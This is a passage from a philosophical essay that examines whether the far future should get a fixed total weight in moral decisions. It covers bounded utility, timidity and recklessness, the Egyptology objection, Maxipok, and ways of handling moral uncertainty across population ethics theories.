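The proof follows the devil's method, starting with any certain prize. If the ranking isn't timid, some larger prize always makes the next slight drop in probability worthwhile, and finitely many such drops bring the probability as low as one likes. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain prize, so the ranking is reckless.

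A cap leads to timidity. Suppose the devil offers far-future lives instead of years, starting from one certain life, and the agent uses the exponential curve with c set to 10¹². The agent accepts the first 13 trades, which give it a 98.7% chance of 10¹³ lives and an expected score of 0.9870. The fourteenth trade would lower the probability to 98.6%, and no prize at that probability can have an expected score above 0.9861. The agent therefore refuses it, even if the devil offers 10¹⁰⁰ lives instead of 10¹⁴.

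In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox by refusing the choice. He describes decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge, and says we can stop using it without being irrational. That may be good advice for a person, but it's little help to an agent with a fixed total weight, because such a weight is meant for very large futures and has a definite meaning only inside a calculation of expected utility.

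### The case for limiting utility

Decision theorists had reasons to limit utility long before anyone worried about the far future. The oldest is the St Petersburg gamble, which gives a ½ chance of 2 units of utility, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The gamble is therefore better than any prize it could pay, and someone who had played it would swap their winnings, however large, for a ticket to play again.

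Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on expected utility theory. For a reckless agent, there are always prizes that make a similar gamble better than every one of the gamble's possible outcomes, provided the agent accepts that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. A cap removes the problem. If the original gamble pays in far-future lives, an agent with the exponential curve and c at 10¹² considers it as good as about 40 lives for certain.

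Reckless agents also face a problem when infinite value is possible. They would give up any certain finite prize for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large finite one, so they must also give it up for the same chance of an infinite prize. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible and must divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for a way to create infinite value. Reckless descendants would probably spend nearly everything on the search and never stop, because they would never be completely certain that it would fail. With a cap, an infinite future scores no more than 1, so the search becomes less worthwhile as its chance of success shrinks.

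Vann McGee gave a different argument in 1999. He constructed a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss, against anyone whose utility has no limit. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne present it as a series of bets on how many tosses a fair coin takes to land tails. The table shows the first four, in units of utility.

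| | Never | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Bet 1 | −1 | +3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | | −4 | +9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | | −10 | +21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | | −22 | +45 |

Every bet has a positive expected value. Bet 2, for example, is worth ½ × (−4) + ¼ × 9 = 0.25. But someone who takes the whole endless series loses one unit overall, no matter when the first tails comes. If it comes on toss 3, they win 21 units on bet 3 and lose 22 on bet 4. If it comes on toss 4, they win 45 on bet 4 and lose 46 on bet 5. The stakes have to keep doubling, so nobody can offer the series to an agent whose utility is limited.

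Arntzenius and his co-authors don't accept that this makes unlimited utility irrational. They compare the bets to an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, she is better off also taking piece 1, and the same is true of every other piece. Yet taking them all is a disaster. Making the better choice in each case can therefore go wrong when there are infinitely many cases, and they conclude that a Dutch book doesn't show an agent to be irrational in such situations. An agent choosing among McGee's bets should pick a finite set, although a larger finite set is always better.

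This reply meets the formal objection, but the agent still behaves strangely. After the first ten bets, it has a 99.8% chance of losing one unit and about a 0.1% chance of winning 3,069. Its expected gain is close to two units, and each further bet raises that expectation slightly while making a loss more likely. McGee's series therefore also leads to recklessness, so it gives people who already accept recklessness no new reason to reject it.

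Limiting utility doesn't remove every such puzzle either. Arntzenius and colleagues split each bet among many people, so that each risks one dollar for a gain of more than two. Each person's bet is favourable even if their personal utility has a limit, but the bookmaker still makes a sure profit from the group. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post on LessWrong, considers McGee's proof a compelling but incomplete case for bounded utility.

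A more serious gap for defenders of a fixed total weight is that these arguments don't establish where the limit should be. An agent could count every life equally up to 10¹⁰⁰ lives and ignore any beyond that. It would be safe from McGee's bets and the St Petersburg gamble, but it would still give the far future much more weight than the near term in every scenario that Greaves and MacAskill list.

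Beckstead and Thomas also point out that doubt about the cap can make an agent reckless again. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in a capped theory and 1% confident in one that counts every life without a cap, and that it combines them in line with expected utility theory and ex ante Pareto. By Harsanyi's theorem, its utility must then be a weighted sum of the two theories' utilities, which is unbounded because one of its terms is. The agent can avoid this by following only the theory it finds most likely, but then it ignores the other theory even when the options are equally good under the likelier one.

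### What caution costs

Beckstead and Thomas challenge timidity with an example that starts with a small prize, since timidity seems mild when the prize is already enormous and even a slight drop in its probability matters. A lottery draw has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to change the mechanism so that it saves 10,000 lives, but fails 1% of the time and then saves only 999. That looks like a clear improvement. The next change raises the number saved to 100,000, or 998 if the mechanism fails. After a thousand such changes, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and a failure saves nobody.

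If these are far-future lives and the agent uses the exponential curve with c = 10¹², it accepts eleven changes and refuses the twelfth. The twelfth change would add 900 trillion lives with a probability of 9.9%, and the agent turns it down to keep a 0.1% chance of saving one more person. The curve is so flat by then that the extra 900 trillion lives are worth less than a thousandth of one life at the start of the curve.

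A person whose utility has an upper limit would be similarly cautious about their own life. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin-flip gambles. In the first, heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happiness and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happiness and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If the utility of 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the limit, the person should choose the first gamble to avoid the risk of an extra second of misery.

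Another way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore small probabilities, which Kosonen lists in *Expected Value Fanaticism* among the alternatives to bounded utility. Beckstead and Thomas consider a careful version that ignores the extreme ends of each gamble except to break ties. It handles the coin well because a 50% chance is far above the threshold, but it does worse than a cap when chances are close to the threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a slightly smaller chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a slightly larger chance of creating one life.

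### Lives that exist anyway

Under a cap, the worth of a gain depends on how much value there is already. If f includes B lives that will exist whatever the agent does, adding k more raises the exponential score by

e^(−B/c) × (1 − e^(−k/c)).

With c at 10¹² and B at 10¹³, every gain is worth 22,000 times less than it would be with no background.

When the agent knows B, the factor e^(−B/c) is the same for every far-future option, so it doesn't change their order. This is a special property of the exponential curve. But even on this curve, the order can change when an option's success depends on the same facts as the background does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy we can't affect contains 10¹⁴ lives. One project would create 10²⁶ lives here, but only if that galaxy is inhabited. Another would create 10¹⁴ lives with a probability of 1 in two trillion, and only if the galaxy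 is empty. The first creates a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability. The capped agent chooses the second because its score is already almost at the cap if the galaxy is inhabited. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid view has some case of this kind, if lives in distant places count as much as lives here.

Such cases undermine the claim that caps rule out long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a utopia has good historical records, but a few unlikely conspiracy theories hold that someone faked them to hide a terrible past. Suppose that f includes 10¹³ good past lives, or none if a conspiracy theory with a probability of 0.1% is true. The agent can choose either an option that adds a billion good lives if the records are right or one that adds 100 million if they are false. The second option adds about 10,000 times fewer lives in expectation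 but raises the expected score more than twice as much, so the agent chooses it.

Philosophers call complaints like these the Egyptology objection. Wilkinson recounts in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit first raised it in the 1980s against average utilitarianism. On that view, the case for creating a new person can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Views that add up value avoid the objection, with or without per-unit weights, because the Egyptians contribute the same amount to every option's total and that amount cancels when the agent compares the options.

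A defender of the cap can leave the Egyptians and distant galaxies out of f, as the third section already required, and this removes the most striking cases. But f still includes many lives beyond the agent's control. If other people's efforts have already made a future of 10¹³ lives certain, the agent will see almost no point in adding a billion more. The agent could also exclude the 10¹³ lives by counting only the difference its own act makes, but Beckstead and Thomas note that this approach has problems of its own.

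Another reply is that nobody can fully satisfy the principle behind the objection. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither Beckstead and Thomas's argument from distant places nor a related argument by Wilkinson persuasive. Wilkinson sets out Russell's main result, which uses two tickets for the same St Petersburg gamble. One pays if a coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails, so they are equally good. In the example, the world will also contain the winnings of a heads ticket, whatever the agent chooses.

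If the agent also takes the heads ticket, its winnings double on heads and it gets nothing on tails. That gives a ½ chance of 0, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. If it takes the tails ticket instead, it gets the payout of one gamble whichever way the coin lands, with a ½ chance of 2, a ¼ chance of 4, a ⅛ chance of 8, and so on. The tails ticket is now better, because the only difference is that it gives 2 where the heads ticket gives 0. So for a fanatical agent too, a background it can't affect has changed the ranking of two options that were otherwise equally good.

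So both sides sometimes let unaffected value decide their choices. The problem is worse for a capped agent, which does this in choices with two or three outcomes, while an agent that adds up value does it only for gambles with infinitely many possible prizes. Wilkinson maintains that the Egyptology argument for fanaticism survives Russell's result if its premises are stated with some care. Beckstead and Thomas object to how much a capped agent's choices depend on the background. They allow that modest dependence might be acceptable, and someone who thinks the thousandth happy planet matters less than the first already accepts some.

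### When the future could be terrible

If the far future could be worse than nothing, the agent needs the third section's two-sided curve, f/(c + |f|), which runs from −1 to 1 and flattens out for terrible futures as it does for wonderful ones. Suppose a future contains as much bad as 10¹⁴ good lives contain good, so f is −10¹⁴. With c at 10¹², that future scores −0.9901, and one a hundred times worse scores −0.9999. The difference is slightly smaller than the difference between an empty future and one with ten billion good lives. The agent would therefore let the suffering grow a hundredfold if, in an equally likely situation, this added ten billion good lives to a future that would otherwise be empty.

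*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, tests a lower limit with a future it calls Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this happen or build a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly first or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, building it is worthwhile only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10%, which fits the risk of the larger hell.) On the curve above, starting from −10¹⁴, the agent would build it for any chance of a painless end above 0.9%.

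Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about bad outcomes even harder to accept than timidity about good ones. Extra happy years might conceivably matter less and less to someone who already has billions of them, but extra years of agony don't seem to become any less bad.

Removing the lower limit while keeping the upper one is no better, because it leads to fanaticism about bad outcomes instead of good ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* supposes that a happy society of a hundred billion people is already close to the upper limit. Humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems, so a future that used them all to produce suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a 1 in 10²² chance of such a future would make the expected value of human survival negative, and the agent might do best to promote extinction.

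A straight-line score avoids both results if the agent sets its ends at the best and worst futures that physics allows. A hell twice as large is then twice as bad, and the far future still can't count for more than its fixed share of the total weight. But if the worst possible future fills 10²² star systems with suffering, a hell confined to our own system lowers the score by about one part in 10²², so the agent would give it almost no weight.

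### Does a cap justify focusing only on existential risk?

If improving on an adequate future adds almost no value, then perhaps an agent who cares about the far future should only try to make sure that humanity reaches an adequate one. Bostrom proposed a rule of this kind, called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that Maxipok is justified only if nearly all possible futures have either almost no value or very high value, and nothing we do could lead to a future in between. The paper calls this condition Dichotomy and considers an upper limit on value as one of three arguments for it.

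The argument has some intuitive support. The paper describes a society of a hundred billion very happy people who are free, at peace and surrounded by restored nature. Most of us wouldn't trade a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If a future like this is already near the limit, most futures that go reasonably well may be too.

The paper tests Maxipok with a proposed world government that would cut the risk of extinction by terrorists from 1% to zero. The government would also make society more authoritarian and permanently reduce the value of the future by 5%. Maxipok recommends creating this government. An agent that adds up value should refuse, because a 99% chance of the future's full value is worth more than 95% of that value. Whether a capped agent should agree depends on the size of c. The table assumes that if humanity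 survives without the government, the future would contain 10¹⁶ lives' worth of value.

| How the agent scores the future | Without the government | With the government |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| Exponential curve, c = 10¹² | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Exponential curve, c = 10¹⁶ | 0.626 | 0.613 |

The agent follows Maxipok when c is 10¹², since losing 5% of such a vast future doesn't lower its score, but not when c is 10¹⁶. The cap supports Maxipok only if it is low compared with the futures humanity is likely to reach. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that the cap can't be so low that the world is already close to it, because the far future could then add little value and there would be no strong reason to protect it. The cap must therefore fall within a fairly narrow range, and the idea of a cap doesn't itself imply that it will.

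The paper's other objections are less damaging to a fixed total weight than to capped theories that include all value everywhere. One is close to Tarsney and Thomas's point about large background populations. The agent avoids it by leaving the background out of f. Another is that badness has no lower limit, so bad futures could differ enormously in value instead of clustering near zero. The agent has already set a lower limit, which has the drawback described above.

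However, even that limit allows futures in between. Different groups might divide up space, and some might use their share to produce suffering while others produce happiness. The total could then fall anywhere between very good and very bad, even if every happy society on its own would reach the cap. An agent could improve such a future by helping better values spread before anyone divides the resources, and this wouldn't count as preventing an existential catastrophe.

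Uncertainty weakens the case further. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if we average a view in which futures fall into two separate groups with a view in which they don't, the result usually doesn't have two groups either, unless far more is at stake in the first view. It finds no reason to think that the best futures would be more valuable if value had a limit. Suppose the agent gives each of the two values of c in the table a probability of 50%, with both scores running from 0 to 1. The expected score is then 0.807 with the world government and 0.808 without it, so the agent narrowly rejects the government even though it believes that some kind of cap is correct.

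## What reasons are there for adopting a fixed weight?

The case for bounded utility supports some limit on how much the far future can count, but not specifically a limit near half, so someone who gives the future a fixed total weight of 50% needs other reasons. Manheim appealed to what people already value. Others in the 2021 discussion brought up partiality towards people alive today and uncertainty about which moral theory is right.

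### Values that people already have

Manheim conceded that his intuitions had led him to his conclusion. Balancing the near term and the long term seemed to him the only workable approach, and many people he had talked to seemed to share this intuition. If people do care about both periods in this way, a utility function with two weighted parts describes their values, and they don't have to derive it from a moral theory.

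Yudkowsky thought people could easily settle into an equilibrium in which part of them cares about the distant future and other parts enjoy different things. He was happy for people to devote 25%, 50% or 75% of themselves to the future, and preferred this to their tearing themselves apart with guilt and achieving little. But he thought no utilitarian argument could justify such a split. He argued that if the future matters at all to the part of us that cares "abstractly and according to numbers", it will matter far more than the present. Exponential discounting prevents this, but it would make one ice cream now worth more than a galaxy of happy beings ten million years from now, which he called crazy. He thought Manheim had reached his conclusion because of this equilibrium and should cite it as his justification.

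A fixed total weight avoids the ice cream problem. Suppose the galaxy holds a billionth of the future's potential value. With a 50/50 split, a linear score and a near-term range of 10¹⁰ lives, losing the galaxy is as bad as losing ten people now, so the agent wouldn't give it up for an ice cream. But the agent would let the galaxy die to save eleven people now, which someone with Yudkowsky's number-following motive would find almost as crazy.

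Manheim replied that he had never claimed that exactly 50% was justified. He argued that any single weighting of the two concerns gives a coherent ranking of outcomes, which protects the agent from Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss). He also denied that it is more correct to start from a utilitarianism that ignores time than from what humans care about.

His point about coherence is right, but it gives little support for a fixed weight, because an agent who counts every life equally also has a coherent ranking, and so does one who ignores the far future. Some versions of the fixed weight aren't coherent. The agent with the moving 100-year boundary would pay a little in 2026 to lock a fund until 2300, and after 2050 would pay far more to break the lock. It would end up where it started, but with less money. To avoid this, the agent has to fix the boundary and the scoring rule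 in advance.

The argument therefore rests mostly on intuition, and people's intuitions differ. William Kiely said in the same discussion that his own enjoyment of ice cream has trivial value compared with his effect on future people. He said he still eats it because miserable people do less good. Manheim asked why we should work around a value that humans can't get rid of, instead of including it in what we try to maximise. He thought Kiely's view was coherent but that few would accept it, since Kiely would have to endorse personal pain if evidence showed that it did more good. Kiely largely agreed with this description, though he didn't think morality necessarily *required* anyone to endure the pain. Manheim's argument may persuade people who already share his values, but it gives Kiely no reason to change his.

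### Protection against terrible sacrifices

Manheim also worried that strong longtermism could justify almost any atrocity for a minuscule reduction in long-term risk. Yudkowsky answered that short-term goals raise the same problem. He argued that we have a taboo against committing atrocities for a better future because they almost never bring the promised benefits, whether those benefits are expected in two years or in a million. Without the taboo, even the goal of better school lunches could seem to justify kidnapping businessmen to pay for them.

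Another participant, zdgroff, thought the size of the stakes did matter. Bad lunches for thousands of children obviously can't justify torturing hundreds of thousands of people, but strong longtermism has no comparable upper limit. He mentioned Steven Pinker's argument that utopian movements tend to commit atrocities because their goal seems important enough to justify anything.

Some arithmetic supports zdgroff's view. If 10¹⁶ future lives count in full, an act that kills a million people is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. With a fixed weight of 50% and a near-term range of eight billion lives, the act has to lower the risk by 1 in 16,000. A long record of failed atrocities might convince us that the next one won't lower the risk by 1 in 16,000, but no historical record is precise enough to rule out a reduction of 1 in 10 billion. Yudkowsky's argument is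 therefore much easier to apply under a fixed weight.

Still, a fixed weight is a roundabout way to prevent atrocities. An agent who used one would commit a massacre if convinced that it would lower the risk by 1 in 1,000. A rule against killing innocent people forbids the massacre directly, and someone who accepts such a rule can value future lives in any way.

### A separate budget for present people

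Toby Tremlett suggested that Manheim had misidentified the source of his unease. Greaves and MacAskill's argument concerns how to use the time and money that someone has set aside for doing good impartially. It doesn't cover how much to set aside. Perhaps Manheim was uneasy because the impartial budget seemed likely to take over his life. He could keep some of his resources for people alive today, admit that this choice is not impartial, and spend the rest as a strong longtermist would.

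Manheim replied that he wanted the balance inside the impartial budget. He gives at least 10% of his budget to altruistic causes and reserves some of that for GiveWell and the Against Malaria Foundation, partly because he is unsure that possible future lives deserve priority. He also disliked Tremlett's remark that nobody can live an entirely impartial life. He thought it implied that everyone is morally compromised, and he thought something is wrong with an ethics in which everyone is condemned for missing a standard nobody can meet.

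Tremlett answered that if Manheim thought even an impartial altruist shouldn't be a strong longtermist, he needed to show where the longtermist's argument fails. Otherwise, Manheim could simply accept that he wasn't entirely impartial.

Manheim can identify the condition he rejects, because a fixed total weight is incompatible with value adding up across people. But he would need to explain why the value of saving a future person should depend on how many others could live, and he doesn't do so in his post. Tremlett's proposal doesn't need that explanation. Its weakness is that partiality usually means special concern for friends, family or fellow citizens, while the people who receive malaria nets are strangers to most donors. A donor would have to feel a special tie to everyone alive at the same time.

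The two proposals also lead to different choices. Suppose a donor has $10,000 and finds a project to reduce extinction risk that is a thousand times more effective than any known before. With a separate budget of $5,000 for present people, the donor still spends $5,000 on nets. With a fixed total weight, the donor may well give everything to the new project. A separate budget protects present people more reliably but, as with Open Philanthropy's divided capital described earlier, it can lead the donor to pass over a project that is good for both the present and the future.

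Other participants thought that uncertainty about what we can achieve would produce a similar balance without any special values. The forum user elifland was uncomfortable with discounting future people and preferred to base the balance on how hard it is to predict distant effects. Another user, asolomonr, suggested assuming that most attempts to affect the far future do roughly as much harm as good, so that only a few well-supported ones deserve money. Such uncertainty is a good reason for caution today, but that reason would disappear if our predictions improved. Manheim asked what the balance should be if we were certain of our impact, a question we can answer only by making a claim about values.

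### Uncertainty between moral theories

In the discussion, Carl Shulman described his position as closer to Manheim's "regular longtermism" than to strong longtermism. He treats longtermism as one of several moral views that deserve weight, and thinks it justifies at least modest sacrifices for things like refuges and seed vaults, but not "extreme fanatical ones". Someone torn between moral theories might therefore arrive at something like a fixed weight, depending on how they combine the theories.

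In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) defend treating moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. Under a given moral theory, an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. For each option, the agent multiplies its choiceworthiness under each theory by how likely they think that theory is to be true (their credence in it), then adds up the results.

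Take an agent who divides its credence between two theories. On a present-only view, value is the number of near-term lives, n. On the total view, it is n + f, where f is the number of far-future lives. If the agent's credence in the total view is p and both theories value a near-term life equally, expected choiceworthiness is

(1 − p) × n + p × (n + f) = n + pf.

The agent's credence has become a per-unit weight, so at a credence of 50%, each future life counts half as much as a near-term life. Manheim rejected this reading of "50%".

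The agent could instead rescale the theories before combining them, so that the distance between the best and worst outcomes is the same on each. This is range normalisation. With N near-term and F far-future lives at stake, the combined value is

(1 − p) × n/N + p × (n + f)/(N + F).

When F is much larger than N, this is almost the same as (1 − p) × n/N + p × f/F, so the credence acts as a fixed total weight. The table shows the far future's share of the total when N is 10¹⁰.

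| Credence in the total view | Share if F is 10¹⁶, no rescaling | Share if F is 10²⁴, no rescaling | Share after range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9998% | 99.999999999998% | 50% |
| 1% | 99.99% | 99.9999999999% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 99.999999% | 0.0001% |

Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that the pattern in the middle columns is quite general. As the number of lives grows, expected choiceworthiness increasingly favours the option that is best on the total view, or on a close relative of it, however low the agent's credence in that view. This holds even if the agent also has credence in the average view and in theories on which extra lives add diminishing value, because the amount at stake on those theories stays bounded.

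The total view can determine the decision even if the expected future is not astronomically large. In one example, humanity can expect another million years with seven billion people per century, and the present generation can give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The sacrifice's net benefit on the total view is 99 times its net loss on a present-only view. When the views are weighted by credence, a credence of just over 1% in the total view is therefore enough to justify the sacrifice. In another example, people can settle 100,000 planets by accepting a 10% lower quality of life for a century, and the ratio is 100 million. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take such results as a reason to reject this way of handling moral uncertainty.

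These results depend on how the theories' units compare, which the theories don't specify. Suppose population A has four people with an average welfare of 50, and population B has 16 with an average of 25. The average view prefers A by 25, and the total view prefers B by 200. An agent with equal credence in both would choose B. But if all the average view's figures were multiplied by a million, the agent would choose A, although the average view would still rank everything in the same order and proportions.

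### Giving each theory equal influence

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose that theories with equal credence should have "equal say" over the agent's decisions. One of their reasons is that an extreme theory can otherwise determine what the agent should do even at very low credence. For example, someone might be 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but give the rest of their credence to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Without rescaling, this person shouldn't tell a lie even to save billions of people.

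One objection to giving theories equal say is that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a choice, we should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors disagree among themselves about whether equal say shows how theories really compare. But they argue that it is useful even if it doesn't, either as a safeguard against fanatical theories or as a way to decide when no true comparison exists.

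Range normalisation would yield Manheim's 50%, but they reject it because it depends only on the extremes. In their example, Sophie can lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that sorts almost all acts into right and wrong. After range normalisation, the lie is as wrong on the second theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the first. Range normalisation therefore implies that Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

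Their preferred method is to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a theory's values are spread over all the options the agent might face. They imagine a theory that ranks all options equally and so has no influence. The further a theory is from this one, the more influence it has. On the usual measure of distance, a theory is further away when its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is larger.

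Equal variance doesn't give the far future equal total weight. Suppose that, measured by standard deviation, an agent's options vary by 1,000 near-term lives and by one in a billion in the chance of extinction. If there are 10¹⁶ lives to come, that variation in extinction risk amounts to ten million future lives. If the agent gives the present-only and total views equal credence, about 10,000 future lives are worth one near-term life, and the whole future is worth 10¹² near-term lives. With N at 10¹⁰, the far future has about 99% of the total weight. The share would still be 99% if the future could hold 10²⁴ lives and the agent's options changed the chance of extinction by just as much. So the total weight is the same in both cases, but its level depends on the choices the agent expects to face as well as on its credence.

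Even this holds only if the agent rescales each case separately. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend rescaling once, over every decision the agent might face, using the probabilities it had before it learned anything. They show that rescaling separately for each decision can lead the agent to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the agent instead rescales only once, its exchange rate stays the same when it discovers how large the universe is, so each unit of future value has a constant weight.

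*Best utility normalisation method to date?* considers rescaling utilities separately for each possible value of an unknown fact, and notes that total utilitarianism then gets less weight in large universes and more in small ones. A fixed total weight requires this. But if an agent rescales this way while its far-future part cares about amounts of value, it will refuse trades between universes that both of its parts want, as described in the section on the size of the future.

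### Parliaments and bargains

Manheim thought a moral parliament might be a reasonable way to reach his position. In this model, which Bostrom proposed and Newberry and Ord developed, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. A theory with 1% of the delegates can't outvote the others just because it implies that more is at stake. But the delegates can still trade with each other, and Dai's example showed that their trades may undo any fixed balance.

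A more exact version uses bargaining theory. In the Nash bargaining solution, named after John Nash, the two sides choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes this as one way of putting theories on a common scale. Suppose the present-only and total views must divide a budget of 100, with x going to the near term, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. If value is proportional to spending and the near-term benefits are a negligible part of what the total view counts, the product of their gains is proportional to x × (100 − x), which is highest when x is 50. Making the future a million times larger multiplies the product by a million for every x, so the best division stays the same.

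This gives a stable split of the budget, as the logarithmic function in the fifth section did. But the split depends on when the sides bargain. If they bargain before they know whether the future is small or 1,000 times larger, and both sizes are equally likely, the same rule gives the whole budget to the near term if the future turns out to be small and to the far future if it turns out to be large.

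Moral uncertainty therefore gives only limited support for a fixed weight. It yields one only if the agent equalises the theories' influence by normalising their ranges, and does this separately for every possible size of the future. Even then, the weight equals the agent's credence in the total view, so it should change when new arguments change that credence. Someone who became 90% confident in the total view would have to raise the far future's weight to 90%, whereas someone who simply values the near and far future equally would not.

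### What people's answers show

If the best reason for a fixed weight is that people's values have this form, their survey answers should show it. In a survey on human extinction that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents found extinction "uniquely bad" without any prompting. Suppose this means they thought the step from 99% of people dying to everyone dying is worse than the step from nobody dying to 99% dying. Suppose also that humanity would fully recover from the smaller disaster. Someone who gives the far future a fixed share of the total weight should then give this answer if that share is more than 49.5%. The 23% would then be those who value the future at least as much as Manheim proposed.

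But the same answer is also consistent with other values. If eight billion people are alive now and 130 million are born every year forever, then anyone who counts all lives equally, or who discounts future lives at less than about 1.7% a year, should also find extinction uniquely bad.

A better test would vary the size of the future in two ways. Researchers would tell some respondents that humanity could last for many more centuries, and others that each century could contain many more people, then ask both groups what they would give up to lower the risk of extinction.

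| Respondent's values | If the future is longer | If each century has more people |
|---|---|---|
| Every life counts equally | Gives up more | Gives up more |
| Discounts at 1% a year | Gives up hardly any more | Gives up more |
| Fixed total weight | No change | No change |

This test also has a problem, because respondents who ignore large numbers would give the same answer each time and so appear to have a fixed total weight. Evidence from other areas suggests that many people would do this. The jurors whom Wilkinson mentions ignored a ten-thousandfold difference in the chance of a false match, which is plainly a mistake, and people in the experiments on importance weights responded too little to changes in range. Someone who gives the future 50% whether it holds 10¹⁶ lives or 10²⁴ may be making the same error.

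Researchers could test whether a fixed weight reflects people's values or an error by showing the same people both futures side by side and explaining the consequences. People who care about the share of potential achieved should accept that saving a million future lives matters 100 million times less in the larger future. Those who find this absurd were probably not expressing a fixed weight.

The extinction survey is some evidence that people's views are unsettled. The share who found extinction uniquely bad more than doubled when respondents were prompted to consider long-term consequences, which they could have done unprompted. The further rise when they imagined a much better future is weaker evidence, because such a future is worth more whether people add up value or measure it as a share of what is possible.

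Exchange rates for individual benefits count against a fixed weight. Chichilnisky tentatively suggested that people discount at about 2% a year over a century. If that applies to lives, one life today is worth about seven lives in 100 years. With ten billion near-term lives and 10¹⁶ lives to come, a fixed weight of 50% makes one near-term life worth a million lives just after the boundary. But if seven future lives are worth one life today, however far away they are, the future lives outweigh the near-term ones by more than 100,000 to one. Many people may find both a moderate exchange rate and an even split reasonable, but the two are incompatible when the future is this large.
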